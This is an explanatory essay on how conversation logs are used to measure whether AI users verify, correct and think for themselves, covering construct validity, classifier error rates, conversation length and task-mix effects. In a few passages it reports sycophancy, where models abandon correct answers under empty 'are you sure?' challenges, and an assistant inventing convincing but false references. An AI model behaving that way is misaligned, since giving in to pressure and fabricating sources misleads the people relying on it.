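# Measuring whether AI users think for themselves: what verification, correction and query complexity can show

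## What epistemic independence means and why it is measured by proxy

Epistemic independence is a person's ability and readiness to form, test and revise beliefs by their own judgement, here while using an AI assistant such as ChatGPT or Claude. Companies and researchers want to know whether users keep it, but they cannot observe it directly. Instead, they use conversation records to measure how often users check an answer (the verification rate), how often users dispute or amend one (the correction rate), and how demanding the questions are (query complexity). Each of these is a proxy, an observable behaviour measured in place of independence itself. How good the proxies are depends on what independence is and how much of it appears in transcripts.

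Suppose a user asks an assistant how many days there are from 3 March to 17 May. The assistant answers 74, and the user types "are you sure?" The user might have a vague feeling that the number is too low, or might ask this after every answer. Or the user might have counted 61 days from 3 March to 3 May and added 14 to get 75. The transcript up to this point would be the same in all three cases, although only in the third has the user worked out the correct answer.

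The assistant's next reply does little to show whether a user challenged it out of habit or for a reason. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) cites earlier work in which a bare "are you sure?" made models change their answer on 46% of classifications, averaged over ten models and seven tasks. *Not One Belief* (2026) reports that in conversational question answering, such empty challenges turned correct answers into wrong ones and did not fix wrong ones. *Room to Reconsider* (2026), however, reports that a challenge with no information in it can help a model correct itself if the model has room to reason before it answers. A user who challenges out of habit may therefore get the right answer by luck or lose one they already had, so a log of a successful challenge is poor evidence that the user knew why the answer was wrong.

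### Four meanings of independence

The simplest meaning of epistemic independence is using AI less, which is easy to count but probably the least informative measure. In *Understanding, Protecting, and Augmenting Human Cognition with Generative AI*, a synthesis of a workshop of 56 researchers and designers, Tankelevitch, Kittur and colleagues (2025) ask when cognitive "laziness" is effort that people have moved elsewhere. A programmer who lets an assistant write routine code and spends the time saved on the system's design uses AI more and thinks no less. Someone can also use AI less and end up with a worse belief. For example, a first-time investor might learn from an assistant, correctly, that a fee of 2% a year will consume over 40% of the final sum after thirty years, but dismiss this because a machine produced it.

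Independence can also mean relying on AI only when it deserves reliance. Researchers who study how people make decisions with AI advice call this appropriate reliance. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, describe it as the ability to tell correct advice from incorrect and act accordingly. Overreliance is accepting wrong advice, and under-reliance is rejecting correct advice. They distinguish reliance from trust, which is an attitude, because a person may distrust a system and still have to rely on it. A cardiologist can appropriately accept an assistant's answer about a rare drug interaction without questioning it if she knows that it draws on a database that is better than her memory. But someone who accepts everything from a highly accurate system will also be right most of the time. Raees and Papangelis regard this as mere compliance, although it looks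 the same as the cardiologist's acceptance.

A third meaning is keeping the ability to do without AI. *Brainrot* (2026) defines over-reliance as excessive delegation "at the expense of one's own capabilities". A person can over-rely in this sense even on a system that never errs. (Here, "overreliance" always means accepting wrong output.) In *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (2026), a study of how young adults perceive dependence on AI, dependent users said they felt that their abilities were wasting away, and that they felt lost without chatbots even though they knew they were capable. These are perceived losses of ability, not measured ones, and counting the wrong answers people accept would miss them.

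However, losing an ability need not matter much. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), an analysis of 1.5 million conversations with Claude, gives the example of someone who can no longer navigate by the stars but has GPS. This person relies appropriately on a good instrument, even though they could not navigate without it.

Sharma and colleagues are concerned with the remaining meaning, control over one's own judgements. In their framework, a person is disempowered in a given situation to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements are not authentically theirs, or their actions do not fit their values. In one of their examples, a person who cares about a forest but is short of time asks an assistant to draft a public comment on a plan to clear it. If the draft misstates her position and she sends it anyway, she has lost control over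 what she said, although she could have written the comment herself. Sharma and colleagues also point out that children properly defer to parents and that adults sometimes choose to cede authority. They count such heavy deference as harmful only where it leads to distorted beliefs, inauthentic judgements or actions at odds with the person's values.

Epistemic independence, as defined at the start, involves being able to do without AI, tell good advice from bad, and control one's own judgements. It does not require using AI less, so a change in the number of messages a user sends is not evidence for or against it.

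### When depending on others is rational

In *Epistemic Dependence* (1985), the philosopher John Hardwig argues that, for a large share of what anyone believes, checking more for oneself does not mean thinking better, other things equal. He considers two people, A and B, and a proposition p. A has evidence for p. B has none, but has good reasons to believe that A has good reasons to believe p. Hardwig asks whether B's belief in p is rational.

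Hardwig thinks it is, although B's reasons are unusual. They concern A's competence and whether A has done the necessary inquiry, and they don't strengthen the case for p itself. A chain of such appeals has to end with somebody who holds the evidence. Hardwig considers B's belief rational even if B has not carried out the inquiry, could perhaps never become competent to do so, cannot assess A's evidence and may not even understand it. In any complex culture, people collectively know far more than one person can, so if beliefs of this kind were irrational, most beliefs would be, and people would become less rational as their culture's knowledge grew.

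Hardwig concludes that rationality sometimes requires, and does not merely permit, refusing to think for oneself, because someone who reads up a little and then overrules the expert usually ends up with a cruder and less reliable belief. Consulting a second expert about the first only adds another layer of dependence: B has reasons to believe that C has reasons to believe that A has reasons to believe p. Experts also depend on one another. Hardwig describes a particle-physics paper with 99 authors, for which about 50 physicists spent perhaps 50 person-years collecting data and the team then measured 300,000 events to isolate 47 of interest. Many of the authors would not know how a given number in the article was produced. If the result is knowledge, then either people can know things for which they have no evidence, or the knower is the group.

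If Hardwig is right, a user who accepts an assistant's answer on an unfamiliar subject without challenging it may be acting as a rational layperson should. A metric that rises with every challenge will still give that user a lower score.

The natural objection is that the argument depends heavily on B's "good reasons" for trusting A, without which the deference is blind. Hardwig partly concedes this. He writes that rational deference is impossible when a layperson cannot find out who the experts are, and that the layperson's own questions will expose only the more obvious quacks. He also accepts some grounds for refusing to defer, such as that the expert has an interest in the outcome, is lying, or is covering for colleagues. A person who can use these grounds still has to be able to tell when to depend on an expert. Almassi (2007), in *Experts, Evidence, and Epistemic Independence*, rejects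 the claim that beliefs formed by deferring to experts rest on no evidence, but agrees with Hardwig that experts depend on each other. Dellsén, in *The Epistemic Value of Expert Autonomy*, defends thinking for oneself as an ideal for people who serve as experts in a domain, whether or not it suits everyone else. On that view, the amount of checking one should hope for varies with the person and the subject. For example, a heating engineer should weigh an answer about boilers herself, but perhaps should not do the same with an answer about heart rhythms.

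In *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, a paper from Google, Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026) start from Hardwig's premise that nobody can master every subject and ask what would justify trust in an AI system. They answer that the system should be demonstrably competent, make claims that others can test and show to be false, and show good epistemic conduct. One support for Hardwig's argument is weaker for AI, because his A has done the inquiry. Cabitza and Colombo (2026) observe in *Beyond Epistemia* that a language model's answer can have the technical vocabulary, orderly exposition and apparent confidence of knowledge without any observation, source criticism or accountable verification inside the model. But they also object to comparing the model with an idealised lone thinker, because human knowledge has always depended on instruments, archives and institutions. They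 would judge the whole practice, including the points at which somebody verifies. For example, a nurse whose hospital pharmacist reviews every dose has less need to challenge the assistant about doses.

Hardwig's argument seems to apply to AI assistants, provided the user has grounds for relying on the particular assistant for the kind of question being asked, such as a track record, published test results, or experience of where it tends to fail. These grounds distinguish rational deference from credulity. People mostly acquire them before a conversation begins and seldom mention them in it.

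### Why developers count what is in the logs

Running an assistant produces conversation logs as a by-product, and a language model can label them on a much larger scale than interviews allow. Anthropic (2026), the company that makes Claude, examined 9,830 conversations from a single week in January 2026 for its AI Fluency Index, a measure of how skilfully people work with AI that includes checking facts and questioning the model's reasoning. Sharma and colleagues drew their 1.5 million conversations from about a week of December 2025. Experiments are far fewer. After screening 729 search results, Raees and Papangelis kept 22 studies that measured appropriate reliance objectively, and 20 of those used novices. An experimenter has to recruit people, set them tasks and know the right answers in advance. A log analyst doesn't have to do any of this, which is much of the appeal of logs, but it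 also means that the logs usually don't include the right answers.

Conversation data also doesn't show what users believe or understand. The framework behind Anthropic's index lists 24 behaviours, but only 11 are visible when someone talks to Claude. The other 13, such as considering the consequences of sharing AI-generated work, happen elsewhere, and Anthropic calls them arguably some of the most consequential. Even the 11 can happen unseen, since a user can compare a claim with what they already know without typing anything.

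Sharma and colleagues had the same problem with values, which people rarely state to a chatbot, so they mainly report the *potential* for disempowerment in a conversation. They found signs that a user's beliefs had actually been distorted in 0.048% of conversations. They treat this figure as a probable lower bound because someone who acts on bad advice and regrets it may never come back to say so.

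### Construct validity

Psychologists worked on a version of this problem in the 1950s, when they needed rules for judging tests of traits that nobody could observe. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) defines a construct as a postulated attribute of people, assumed to be reflected in test performance. A criterion is an independent measurement used to check the test. Construct validity, as used here, is the degree to which a score measures what people claim it measures, and it becomes an issue when no single criterion fully captures the attribute.

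Their example shows when a tester needs more evidence than a correlation. Suppose a test correlates 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat on hearing that they have failed a psychology exam. If the tester wants only to predict sweating, the coefficient and a description of the sample are enough. But if the tester claims that the test measures proneness to anxiety, further evidence is needed to rule out other explanations, such as that it measures academic ambition. The test should correlate with other signs of anxiety and not with things that would go along with ambition. The same distinction applies to conversation metrics. An accurate count is enough to report that users typed a challenge in 8% of conversations. Saying that users kept their independence in those conversations is a claim about a construct, so it needs further evidence.

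A criterion may be no better than the test it is meant to check. Cronbach and Meehl imagine checking a test of rigidity against a psychiatrist's ratings, then finding that the psychiatrist rated an easy-going patient as rigid partly because the patient straightened a desk blotter. An unassisted test, in which people work without the AI, is an obvious criterion for whether they can do without it. It is a poor criterion for whether they have control over their judgements, because the woman who sent the misleading comment about the forest would have passed.

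A measure can also become more trusted than the criterion first used to validate it. People first trusted the mercury thermometer because it roughly agreed with what felt hot, and they came to trust it over touch once its readings proved more regular and a theory explained them. A conversation metric could in principle do the same, but it would first have to agree with something outside the conversation.

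In *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995), the psychologist Samuel Messick widened the idea. He argued that validity is a property of the meaning people give a score, not of the test itself, and that the requirement for validity applies to any coding of observed behaviour. It therefore applies to a label that a language model attaches to a conversation. Messick named two major threats to validity and held that both are present in every assessment.

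Construct underrepresentation occurs when a measure leaves out part of what it should cover. Anthropic found that fact-checking by users was 3.7 percentage points less common in conversations that produced code, documents or other artifacts. The polished look of the output may have discouraged checking. Or users may have checked it outside the conversation, by running the code or showing the draft to a colleague, and the measure would have missed those checks.

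Construct-irrelevant variance is the opposite problem, in which a score reflects things other than the construct. Messick distinguishes two kinds. Irrelevant difficulty lowers scores for reasons unrelated to the construct, as when a test of subject knowledge requires so much reading that poor readers fail it. Similarly, a user who lets small errors pass without comment because typing in English is laborious would score too low. Irrelevant easiness raises scores, so a user who pastes "double-check your sources" into every conversation because a guide recommended it will be scored as a diligent checker.

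One number can also mix opposite causes. In research on how models respond to pressure, *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) points out that the standard flip rate, the share of answers a model changes when a user pushes back, doesn't distinguish between correcting a mistake and giving in.

A simple pair of questions brings out both faults, and one can put it to any metric. What would the score be if the user understood nothing, and what would it be if they understood everything? Understanding is only part of independence, but a measure that cannot separate these two extremes is unlikely to detect anything finer. In terms of probability, seeing a user challenge an answer changes the odds that they understand the subject by the factor

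P(challenge | understands) ÷ P(challenge | does not understand).

If the two probabilities are equal the factor is 1, and the challenge carries no information about understanding.

Suppose an assistant gets 5% of its answers wrong, and users are scored by the share of answers they challenge. A user who understands everything and challenges only the wrong answers, without missing any, scores 5%. A user who understands nothing scores 0% if they accept every answer and 100% if they always type "are you sure?" The score for full understanding therefore falls between two scores for no understanding, and it changes with the assistant's error rate. A user who understands everything is one twentieth as likely to challenge a given answer as a user who always challenges (0.05 ÷ 1), so in a comparison of these two, a challenge is evidence of *not* understanding. If the comparison is instead with a user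 who always accepts, a single challenge would prove understanding.

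## How conversations are turned into behaviour scores

The examples so far assumed that we know how many answers a user challenged. A log contains only text, so an analyst has to choose which conversations to include, define what counts as a check or a challenge, run a program that applies the definition, and count the results. Each step can change the score even if users' behaviour stays the same. Anthropic's AI Fluency Index, published in February 2026, is a good example because several of the behaviours it measures are close to verification and correction, and because Anthropic is fairly open about the index's weaknesses.

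### From a week of conversations to a percentage

Anthropic kept only conversations with several exchanges and used a screening program to remove greetings, single-word exchanges, test messages and pure chitchat, which left 9,830 conversations. It then reviewed 200 of the chats the program had removed by hand and concluded that such chats did not show any of the behaviours it was looking for. If none of the 200 did, probably fewer than 1.5% of all the removed chats did, so Anthropic has good grounds for saying that the program did not affect the ranking of the behaviours.

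The screener does affect the percentages, however. If it removed a fifth of all conversations, and none of those showed a given behaviour, a rate of 8.7% among the remaining conversations would be 7.0% of the total. Two companies with identical users could therefore publish different rates because they screen differently.

The definitions come from a framework that professors Rick Dakan and Joseph Feller developed with Anthropic. Three of the 11 visible behaviours involve evaluating what the model produces: checking facts and claims that matter, questioning the model when its reasoning doesn't hold up, and identifying when it might be missing context. Anthropic's chart defines the second behaviour as questioning "when AI reasoning doesn't hold up", but elsewhere the report describes it as asking the model to explain its rationale. A user who asks for the rationale behind a sound argument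 fits the report's other description but arguably not the chart's. A classifier that applies the chart's description also has to judge whether the reasoning was sound.

Anthropic used its model Claude Sonnet 4 to run a separate classifier for each behaviour. Each classifier marked the behaviour as present or absent in the conversation as a whole, so someone who questions the model once in forty messages counts the same as someone who questions every answer.

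An alternative is to label each user reply. Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, did this for 489,283 pairs of an assistant's answer and the user's next message, taken from two public collections of chatbot conversations, ShareChat and WildChat. In their scheme, a user is checking if they ask for evidence, an explanation or confirmation without offering a different answer, so "are you sure?" counts. A user is challenging if they dispute the answer or propose a correction, even if they also check it. A user who simply carries on is accepting, whether or not they say they agree. A fourth label covers exchanges with no claim to check, which Biswas and Lin leave out of their rates. Users checked or challenged the answer in 28.7% of the remaining pairs, or 21.6% of all pairs.

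Having one classifier make several judgements at once can also affect the scores. Potts and Sudhof (2026), in *A paradox of AI fluency*, adapted the Index's approach and applied it to 26,958 WildChat conversations. They gave a newer Claude model a single set of instructions to list the user's behaviours, describe the style of interaction and rate the user's overall fluency. The model described the style as "augmentative", meaning that the user worked iteratively with the AI, in 93% of conversations by high-fluency users and under 1% of those by the least fluent. Some of this gap may arise because the model had to justify its fluency rating by citing the behaviours it had just listed. Anthropic's separate classifiers reduce this risk, though the same model still reads each conversation eleven times.

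### What the Index found

Anthropic compared conversations in which users iterated with those in which they did not. It also compared conversations that produced an artifact, such as code or a document, with those that did not. The table gives the percentage of conversations showing each behaviour. Anthropic's chart for iteration omits fact-checking.

| Behaviour | All | No iteration | Iteration | No artifact | Artifact |
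|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions reasoning | 15.8 | 3.2 | 17.9 | 16.2 | 13.0 |
| Identifies missing context | 20.3 | 5.7 | 22.8 | 21.0 | 15.8 |
| Checks facts | 8.7 | – | – | 9.2 | 5.5 |
| Clarifies goal | 51.1 | 30.9 | 54.5 | 49.3 | 64.0 |
| Provides examples | 41.1 | 21.8 | 44.4 | 39.5 | 52.9 |
| Specifies format | 30.0 | 16.1 | 32.4 | 28.3 | 42.8 |

In 85.7% of conversations, users iterated, building on earlier exchanges to refine their work instead of accepting the first response. Users in these conversations were 5.6 times as likely to question the model's reasoning, and they showed an average of 2.67 other behaviours, compared with 1.33 in the remaining conversations.

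In the 12.3% of conversations that included artifacts, users gave more direction but evaluated less. Fact-checking was less common by 3.7 percentage points, questioning by 3.1 points and identifying missing context by 5.2 points. The samples are large enough that these differences are unlikely to be due to chance. The 95% margin of error is about 1.4 points for the fact-checking difference and about 2 points for the questioning difference.

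Besides polish and unseen checking, Anthropic suggests that the artifact result may reflect tasks where looks or function matter more than factual precision, such as designing an interface rather than writing a legal analysis. Of these three explanations, only being swayed by polish would be a lapse of judgement, since checking less can be rational when an error would do little harm.

When discussing iteration, Anthropic also says it doesn't know whether one behaviour causes another or whether something else, such as the complexity of the task, causes both. In *A discussion guide for the AI Fluency Index*, it asks readers whether complex tasks might naturally require both iteration and the other skills. The definitions of iteration and questioning may also overlap. Anthropic advises people to iterate by asking follow-up questions and pushing back on parts that don't feel right, so a single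 message such as "why did you use the median here?" could count as both.

To test its results, Anthropic compared them across days and languages. Most behaviours varied by 1 to 5 percentage points from day to day and by 3 points or fewer across six languages. Iteration was 81.4% on Saturday, compared with a weekday peak of 87.9%. This is evidence that the measurements are reliable, meaning that they give the same result when repeated, but not that they are valid, meaning that they measure what they are supposed to. A classifier that mistakes ordinary questions for fact-checks will probably do so every day, and in French as well as in English.

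A comparison with labels from human readers would be more informative, but Anthropic's report gives none for the eleven classifiers. The only manual review it describes is of the screened-out chats. Sharma and colleagues did publish such a comparison for their disempowerment classifiers, and over 95% of the labels fell within one level of the human rating. That standard is lenient because the scale has only four levels (none, mild, moderate and severe), so a classifier that always answered "mild" would meet it for every conversation that wasn't severe.

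### Classifier error

A yes-or-no classifier can make two kinds of mistake. Its sensitivity is the share of conversations containing the behaviour that it correctly flags, and its specificity is the share of conversations without the behaviour that it correctly leaves alone. Together with the true rate, they determine the rate that it reports:

reported rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate).

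Suppose users check facts in 5% of conversations, and the classifier has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 95%. In 1,000 conversations, it will on average correctly flag 40 of the 50 that contain a check and wrongly flag 47.5 of the other 950. The reported rate is therefore 8.75%, and more than half of the flags are wrong. If checking falls by half, to 2.5%, the classifier correctly flags 20 of 25 conversations and wrongly flags 48.75 of 975. The reported rate is then 6.9%, a fall of only about a fifth. If users stopped checking, the reported rate would still be 5%.

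Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, show that imperfect classifiers overstate rare behaviours and understate common ones. With the error rates above, false alarms and missed cases cancel out at a true rate of 20%, and anything rarer looks more common than it is. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026), a study of content moderation, similarly explains that missed cases lower the estimate by the same proportion however common the category is, whereas the relative error from false alarms grows as the category gets rarer. Fact-checking is the rarest of the Index's 11 behaviours, so its figure is the most vulnerable to false alarms.

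If the two error rates are known, the analyst can work backwards:

true rate = (reported rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

Nobody outside Anthropic knows the error rates of the Index's classifiers, but these errors could greatly change the results. If the classifiers had a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 95%, the formula would convert the reported fact-checking rates of 9.2% without artifacts and 5.5% with them to true rates of 5.6% and 0.7%. Users would then be about eight times as likely to check facts when there was no artifact, compared with about 1.7 times according to the reported rates.

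But this assumes that the classifier errs equally often in both groups. Suppose instead that users check facts in 5% of conversations in both groups, and that sensitivity is 80% in both, but specificity is 98.4% for conversations with artifacts and 94.5% for the others. The classifier would again report 5.5% and 9.2%, even though users checked facts equally often. Such a difference in specificity is plausible, because a classifier might mistake questions such as "was he really the first?" for fact-checks, and these are far more common in conversations about history than in conversations about the layout of a web page.

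To choose between these possibilities, an analyst needs a calibration set, which is a sample of conversations labelled by both people and the classifier. Estimating a specificity of about 95% to within one percentage point takes roughly 1,800 labelled conversations in which the behaviour is absent, and comparing two groups requires a separate estimate for each. This is expensive, but much cheaper than labelling everything by hand.

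Lee and colleagues also assume that people agree on the right labels, or have a procedure for settling disagreements. People often disagree about conversational behaviour. For *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026), the two authors independently labelled WildChat conversations as completed, partially completed or not completed, and agreed on 62% of them. Their kappa was only 0.25, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The language model's labels had a kappa of 0.29 with one author and 0.12 with the other. *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026) reports better agreement among three people who labelled users' messages as collaborative or directive (0.506), but the classifier's agreement with their majority view was 0.269.

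Some labels are much easier to assign than others. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026), which covers users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, found that its classifier was fairly accurate at recognising conversations in which people were asking for information or getting something done. However, human labels matched only 35% of its "expressing" labels, so the study treats that category's rate as a noisy upper bound. Deciding whether a user has questioned faulty reasoning seems at least as hard as deciding whether a message is collaborative. The Index's classifiers may well be more accurate than these, since models and prompts differ, but there is no way to tell without published human labels.

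A partial review of a classifier's labels can be useful, but it has limits. One person reviewed 200 replies that Biswas and Lin's classifier had labelled as checking and 200 that it had labelled as challenging, and agreed with 89% of the checking labels and 92% of the challenging labels. These figures are the classifier's precision, the share of flagged cases that are right. They don't measure how many checks the classifier missed, because the review did not include replies labelled as accepting. Precision also depends on how common the behaviour is. A classifier with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 95% has a precision of 84% when 25% of replies show the behaviour, but only 46% when 5% do.

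Errors matter even more when the score is for one person. Anthropic's online tutorial *The 4 Ds of AI Fluency* offers a prompt that gives users a personal scorecard from their recent conversations, and describes the result as exploratory and not a formal assessment. That caution is sensible because, even if the scorecard labelled conversations with a specificity of 95%, a user who never checked any facts would have a 40% chance of being credited with doing so at least once in ten conversations.

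### Conversation length

Some behaviours count if they occur at least once in a conversation, so longer conversations are more likely to include them, even if the classifier is perfect. Suppose a user has the same probability *p* of questioning the model at every turn, independently of earlier turns. The probability that they question it at least once in *n* turns is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If *p* is 5%, questioning appears in 14% of three-turn conversations and 54% of fifteen-turn conversations. Refining a piece of work takes more turns than accepting the first draft, so iteration and questioning would be correlated even if everyone were equally likely to question the model at each turn.

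This effect could be large enough to account for the Index's main finding. A user can question an answer only after receiving one, so a conversation with two user messages offers one opportunity and a conversation with seven offers six. Suppose users take 3.2% of these opportunities in every kind of conversation. Questioning would then appear in 3.2% of two-message conversations and 17.7% of seven-message conversations, close to Anthropic's figures of 3.2% without iteration and 17.9% with it. Anthropic doesn't report how long the conversations in each group were, so this match doesn't prove that length explains the finding, but the lengths assumed here are not unusual. In Biswas and Lin's data, the average conversation had 6.9 answers that the user replied to in ShareChat and 3.3 in WildChat.

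The assumption that a check or challenge is equally likely in every exchange is clearly too simple. Biswas and Lin looked at conversations with at least five exchanges in which there was something to check. In the top tenth of these conversations, users checked or challenged over 70% of the answers. If the chance were 28.7% in every exchange, fewer than 3% of conversations would reach that level.

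This concentration weakens the effect of length. If one user in ten questions half the answers they get and the other nine never question any, the average is still 5% per turn, but questioning appears in 9% of three-turn conversations and 10% of fifteen-turn conversations. Real conversations presumably lie between this case and the constant 5%, and one can't say where the Index's conversations lie without data on individual turns. Differences between users aren't the only possible cause of the concentration. A user who seldom disputes anything may dispute six answers in a row if the assistant keeps making the same mistake.

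Potts and Sudhof tried to separate fluency from conversation length statistically. Among conversations in which something had gone wrong, they tested what predicted whether the failure was visible, for instance because the user objected. With other factors held constant, each additional turn raised the odds of a visible failure by 14%, and each step up their four-level fluency scale doubled them. Length therefore did not account for the whole association between fluency and visible failure. The doubling is hard to interpret, though, because the model's fluency ratings depended partly on whether users pushed back, which also makes a failure visible.

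An analyst can avoid most of the problem by comparing conversations of similar length or by reporting rates per answer. Rates per answer can mislead, though, because many answers contain nothing to check. A user who spends ten turns choosing a name for a cat will look uncritical unless the analyst removes such exchanges, as Biswas and Lin did.

### Task mix

People check some kinds of answers more than others, so the overall checking rate changes when they start using the assistant for different things. Suppose users check 20% of answers to factual questions and 4% of email drafts. In March, half of their requests are factual questions and half are emails, so the overall rate is 12%. By June, emails make up 80% of requests. The overall rate has fallen by 40%, to 7.2%, although users check each kind of answer as often as before.

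The overall rate can fall while users become more careful. If they check 22% of factual answers and 5% of emails in June, both rates are higher than in March, but the overall rate falls from 12% to 8.4%. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox.

The Index's own figures allow a similar calculation. If the share of conversations with artifacts rose from 12.3% to 50%, while the fact-checking rate stayed at 5.5% in those conversations and 9.2% in the others, the overall rate would drop from 8.7% to about 7.4%. Anthropic describes the Index as a baseline for tracking changes in users' behaviour, and a later edition could easily show such a decline just because people used Claude to write more code.

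Potts and Sudhof found two groups of conversations that could make the public seem, in the monthly totals, to be getting worse at using AI. The first was 4,335 conversations that used variations of a prompt that went viral in 2023, written for the image generator Midjourney. Their classifier rated 98% of these as showing moderate fluency. The prompt had all but disappeared by October 2024, and as it did so the share of moderately fluent users appeared to decline. Potts and Sudhof removed the Midjourney conversations and found that these had driven the decline. The second group was 1,654 conversations from between April and July 2025, which seem to have come from somebody running an automated agent in a group chat. Most of them received the lowest fluency rating, so they produced a sharp rise in the share of minimally fluent "users". There was still a smaller rise without them.

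The usual remedy is to calculate a rate for each task and combine the rates using a fixed mix of tasks. With March's mix of half factual questions and half emails, the June rates of 22% and 5% give 13.5%, which correctly shows an increase from 12%. The method is only as good as the task labels. Biswas and Lin assign a topic from the user's first message, and they acknowledge that this misses later changes of subject. Broad categories can also hide shifts within them, such as when the "writing" category contains fewer grant applications and more birthday messages.

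The comparison between conversations with and without artifacts has the same weakness, because artifacts are more common in some kinds of work than in others. If users check legal analyses more than interface designs, and interface designs more often come as artifacts, conversations with artifacts will show less checking even if artifacts don't affect whether users check. A better test of whether polish discourages checking would compare fact-checking within a single type of task, such as business reports delivered as documents and as plain text.

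### Checking that leaves no trace

When users check an answer outside the chat, by running the code or asking a colleague, and then move on to something else in their next message, the log contains no sign of the check.

When a user checks answers outside the conversation, the label she gets depends on whether the assistant was right. Biswas and Lin point out that such a check may later appear as a challenge or as acceptance. Suppose a programmer runs ten pieces of code from the assistant and nine work. She reports the failure and carries on after the others. Her log shows one challenge, nine acceptances and no checking, although she tested all ten. A colleague who runs none of the code but once types "are you sure?" is recorded as having checked.

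Biswas and Lin's method labels users' replies, so it leaves out the last answer in a conversation, which has no reply. These will often be the answers that users acted on. The method also entirely leaves out conversations in which someone asked one question and left after getting an answer.

Where people check also depends on what the assistant gives them. Only 1.5% of the answers that Biswas and Lin analysed came with a link or another source that the user could inspect, although the published records don't preserve every source. Most users who wanted to verify something therefore had to ask the assistant or look elsewhere. If a developer added links to every answer, some users might click instead of asking, and the measured verification rate would fall even though people were verifying more. In the existing data, however, answers with links were followed by more checking and challenging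 than answers without them. But links were rare, and the answers that had them may have dealt with subjects that people question more anyway.

Checking outside the chat could by itself explain why the Index's fact-checking rate is lower for conversations with artifacts (5.5%) than for those without (9.2%). Suppose users verify facts in 20% of both kinds of conversation. These figures would result if users did 28% of that checking in the chat when there was an artifact and 46% when there was not. This difference seems plausible because artifacts are often easier to test elsewhere.

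Finding out what users do outside the chat would take other evidence, such as screen recordings, records of code being run, or interviews. Hand-labelling more transcripts would not be enough, because human readers see the same text as the classifier. Anthropic says it plans to use qualitative methods to study the behaviours it can't observe in conversations.

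## Verification and what it reveals about understanding

An analyst can't learn anything about people's understanding from how often they verify answers without also knowing what they checked, how they did it, and what they concluded. This would be true even if the analyst could count every check, inside the chat and outside it. A person who types "are you sure?" and a person who redoes a calculation on paper have both verified the answer, but only the second has evidence that doesn't come from the assistant. Careful people also leave many answers unchecked, because checking takes time and many errors do little harm.

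### What each kind of check can add

Asking the same model again takes a few seconds and usually adds little. Unless the model searches the web or reasons for longer, it has no new information, and challenging it without giving a reason can make it drop a correct answer. Visani Scozzi, Makri and Madhyastha (2026), in *Although Powerful, it's not Infallible*, observed 16 academic researchers using assistants of their choice for work they had already planned. One participant asked three times for sources on a new research area. The assistant returned invented references in a convincing academic format and repeated the same two links, which were only partly relevant. A narrower question can work better. Another participant asked whether a paper contained a particular term and got the information they needed.

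Biswas and Lin also count asking for an explanation as checking, but explanations can make people more credulous. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, gave 308 people difficult questions along with answers from a fictitious assistant. They varied whether the answer was right, whether it came with an explanation, and whether it came with clickable sources. Explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers. But when an explanation contradicted itself, people relied less on wrong answers than they did with no explanation. Explanations therefore seem to help people who notice the contradictions in them and to reassure everyone else. However, these participants hadn't asked for the explanations, and someone who asks may read more critically.

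Sources had a better effect in the same experiment. When answers came with sources, people relied more on the right ones and less on the wrong ones. Opening a source can provide evidence from outside the model, but only if the source exists and the user reads it closely enough. Some of the academics followed links to the wrong page or an obsolete one, and others opened papers whose titles matched the question but whose contents didn't support the claim. One participant searched a paper for "mind perception theory", a phrase ChatGPT had used, and found the passage only after removing the word "theory". A reader who stopped after the first search might have decided that ChatGPT had made the idea up.

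Checking an answer by searching elsewhere has the advantage that the assistant doesn't choose the evidence. However, models are trained on web pages, so a search may lead back to the source of the error.

Asking a second model is more useful when the two models make different mistakes. Suppose each gets 10% of yes-or-no questions wrong. If their errors are unrelated, they will agree on the right answer 81% of the time and on the wrong answer 1% of the time, so an answer they agree on has a 1.2% chance of being wrong. If instead each model gets 60% of the other's missed questions wrong, they will agree on the right answer 86% of the time and on the wrong answer 6% of the time, so an answer they agree on has a 6.5% chance of being wrong. A user who doesn't know how much the errors overlap can't tell which figure applies.

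Testing the output usually provides the most independent evidence, because the result doesn't depend on any model's assessment. One of the academics asked ChatGPT for a worked example of a formula, then recalculated the values in a programming environment because they didn't trust its arithmetic. But a test can miss errors it doesn't check for. For example, a program that averages exam marks but treats missing marks as zero will run without an error message.

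A verification rate gives the same credit for each of these acts, although some are far more likely than others to expose a mistake.

### When a check is worth its cost

Checking an answer is worthwhile if

*p* × *d* × *L* > *c*,

where *p* is the chance that the answer is wrong, *d* is the chance that the check will reveal the error if there is one, *L* is the loss that the user avoids by finding it, and *c* is the cost of checking.

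Suppose an unnoticed error would cause an hour of extra work, and a two-minute check would expose half of all errors. Then *L* is 60 minutes, *d* is 0.5 and *c* is 2 minutes, so checking saves time on average if the error rate *p* is above 2 ÷ 30, or 6.7%. If the assistant gets 15% of such answers wrong, a two-minute check saves an average of 4.5 minutes of extra work. If it gets 3% wrong, the same check saves only 0.9 minutes. The same careful user should therefore check every answer at an error rate of 15% and none at 3%.

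If a better model replaced the old one, this user's verification rate would fall from 100% to zero. Of a hundred answers from the old model, 15 would be wrong, and the user's checks would miss 7.5 of them on average. Of a hundred from the new model, 3 would be wrong, and the user would accept all 3, fewer than half as many errors as before. A complacent user who stopped checking while the error rate stayed at 15% would accept 15 errors, but their verification rate would show the same fall.

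A falling verification rate can therefore mean complacency or good calibration, where users match their checking to the actual risk. To tell them apart, an analyst needs to know how often the assistant was wrong on that user's questions before and after the fall. Knowing which checks the user still makes also helps. A calibrated user will keep checking where errors are likely or harmful, such as the dose of a medicine, and will drop checks on things like synonyms. Finally, the analyst can look at what the user does when the risk rises again, for instance after moving to a subject that the assistant handles badly. A calibrated user should start checking again.

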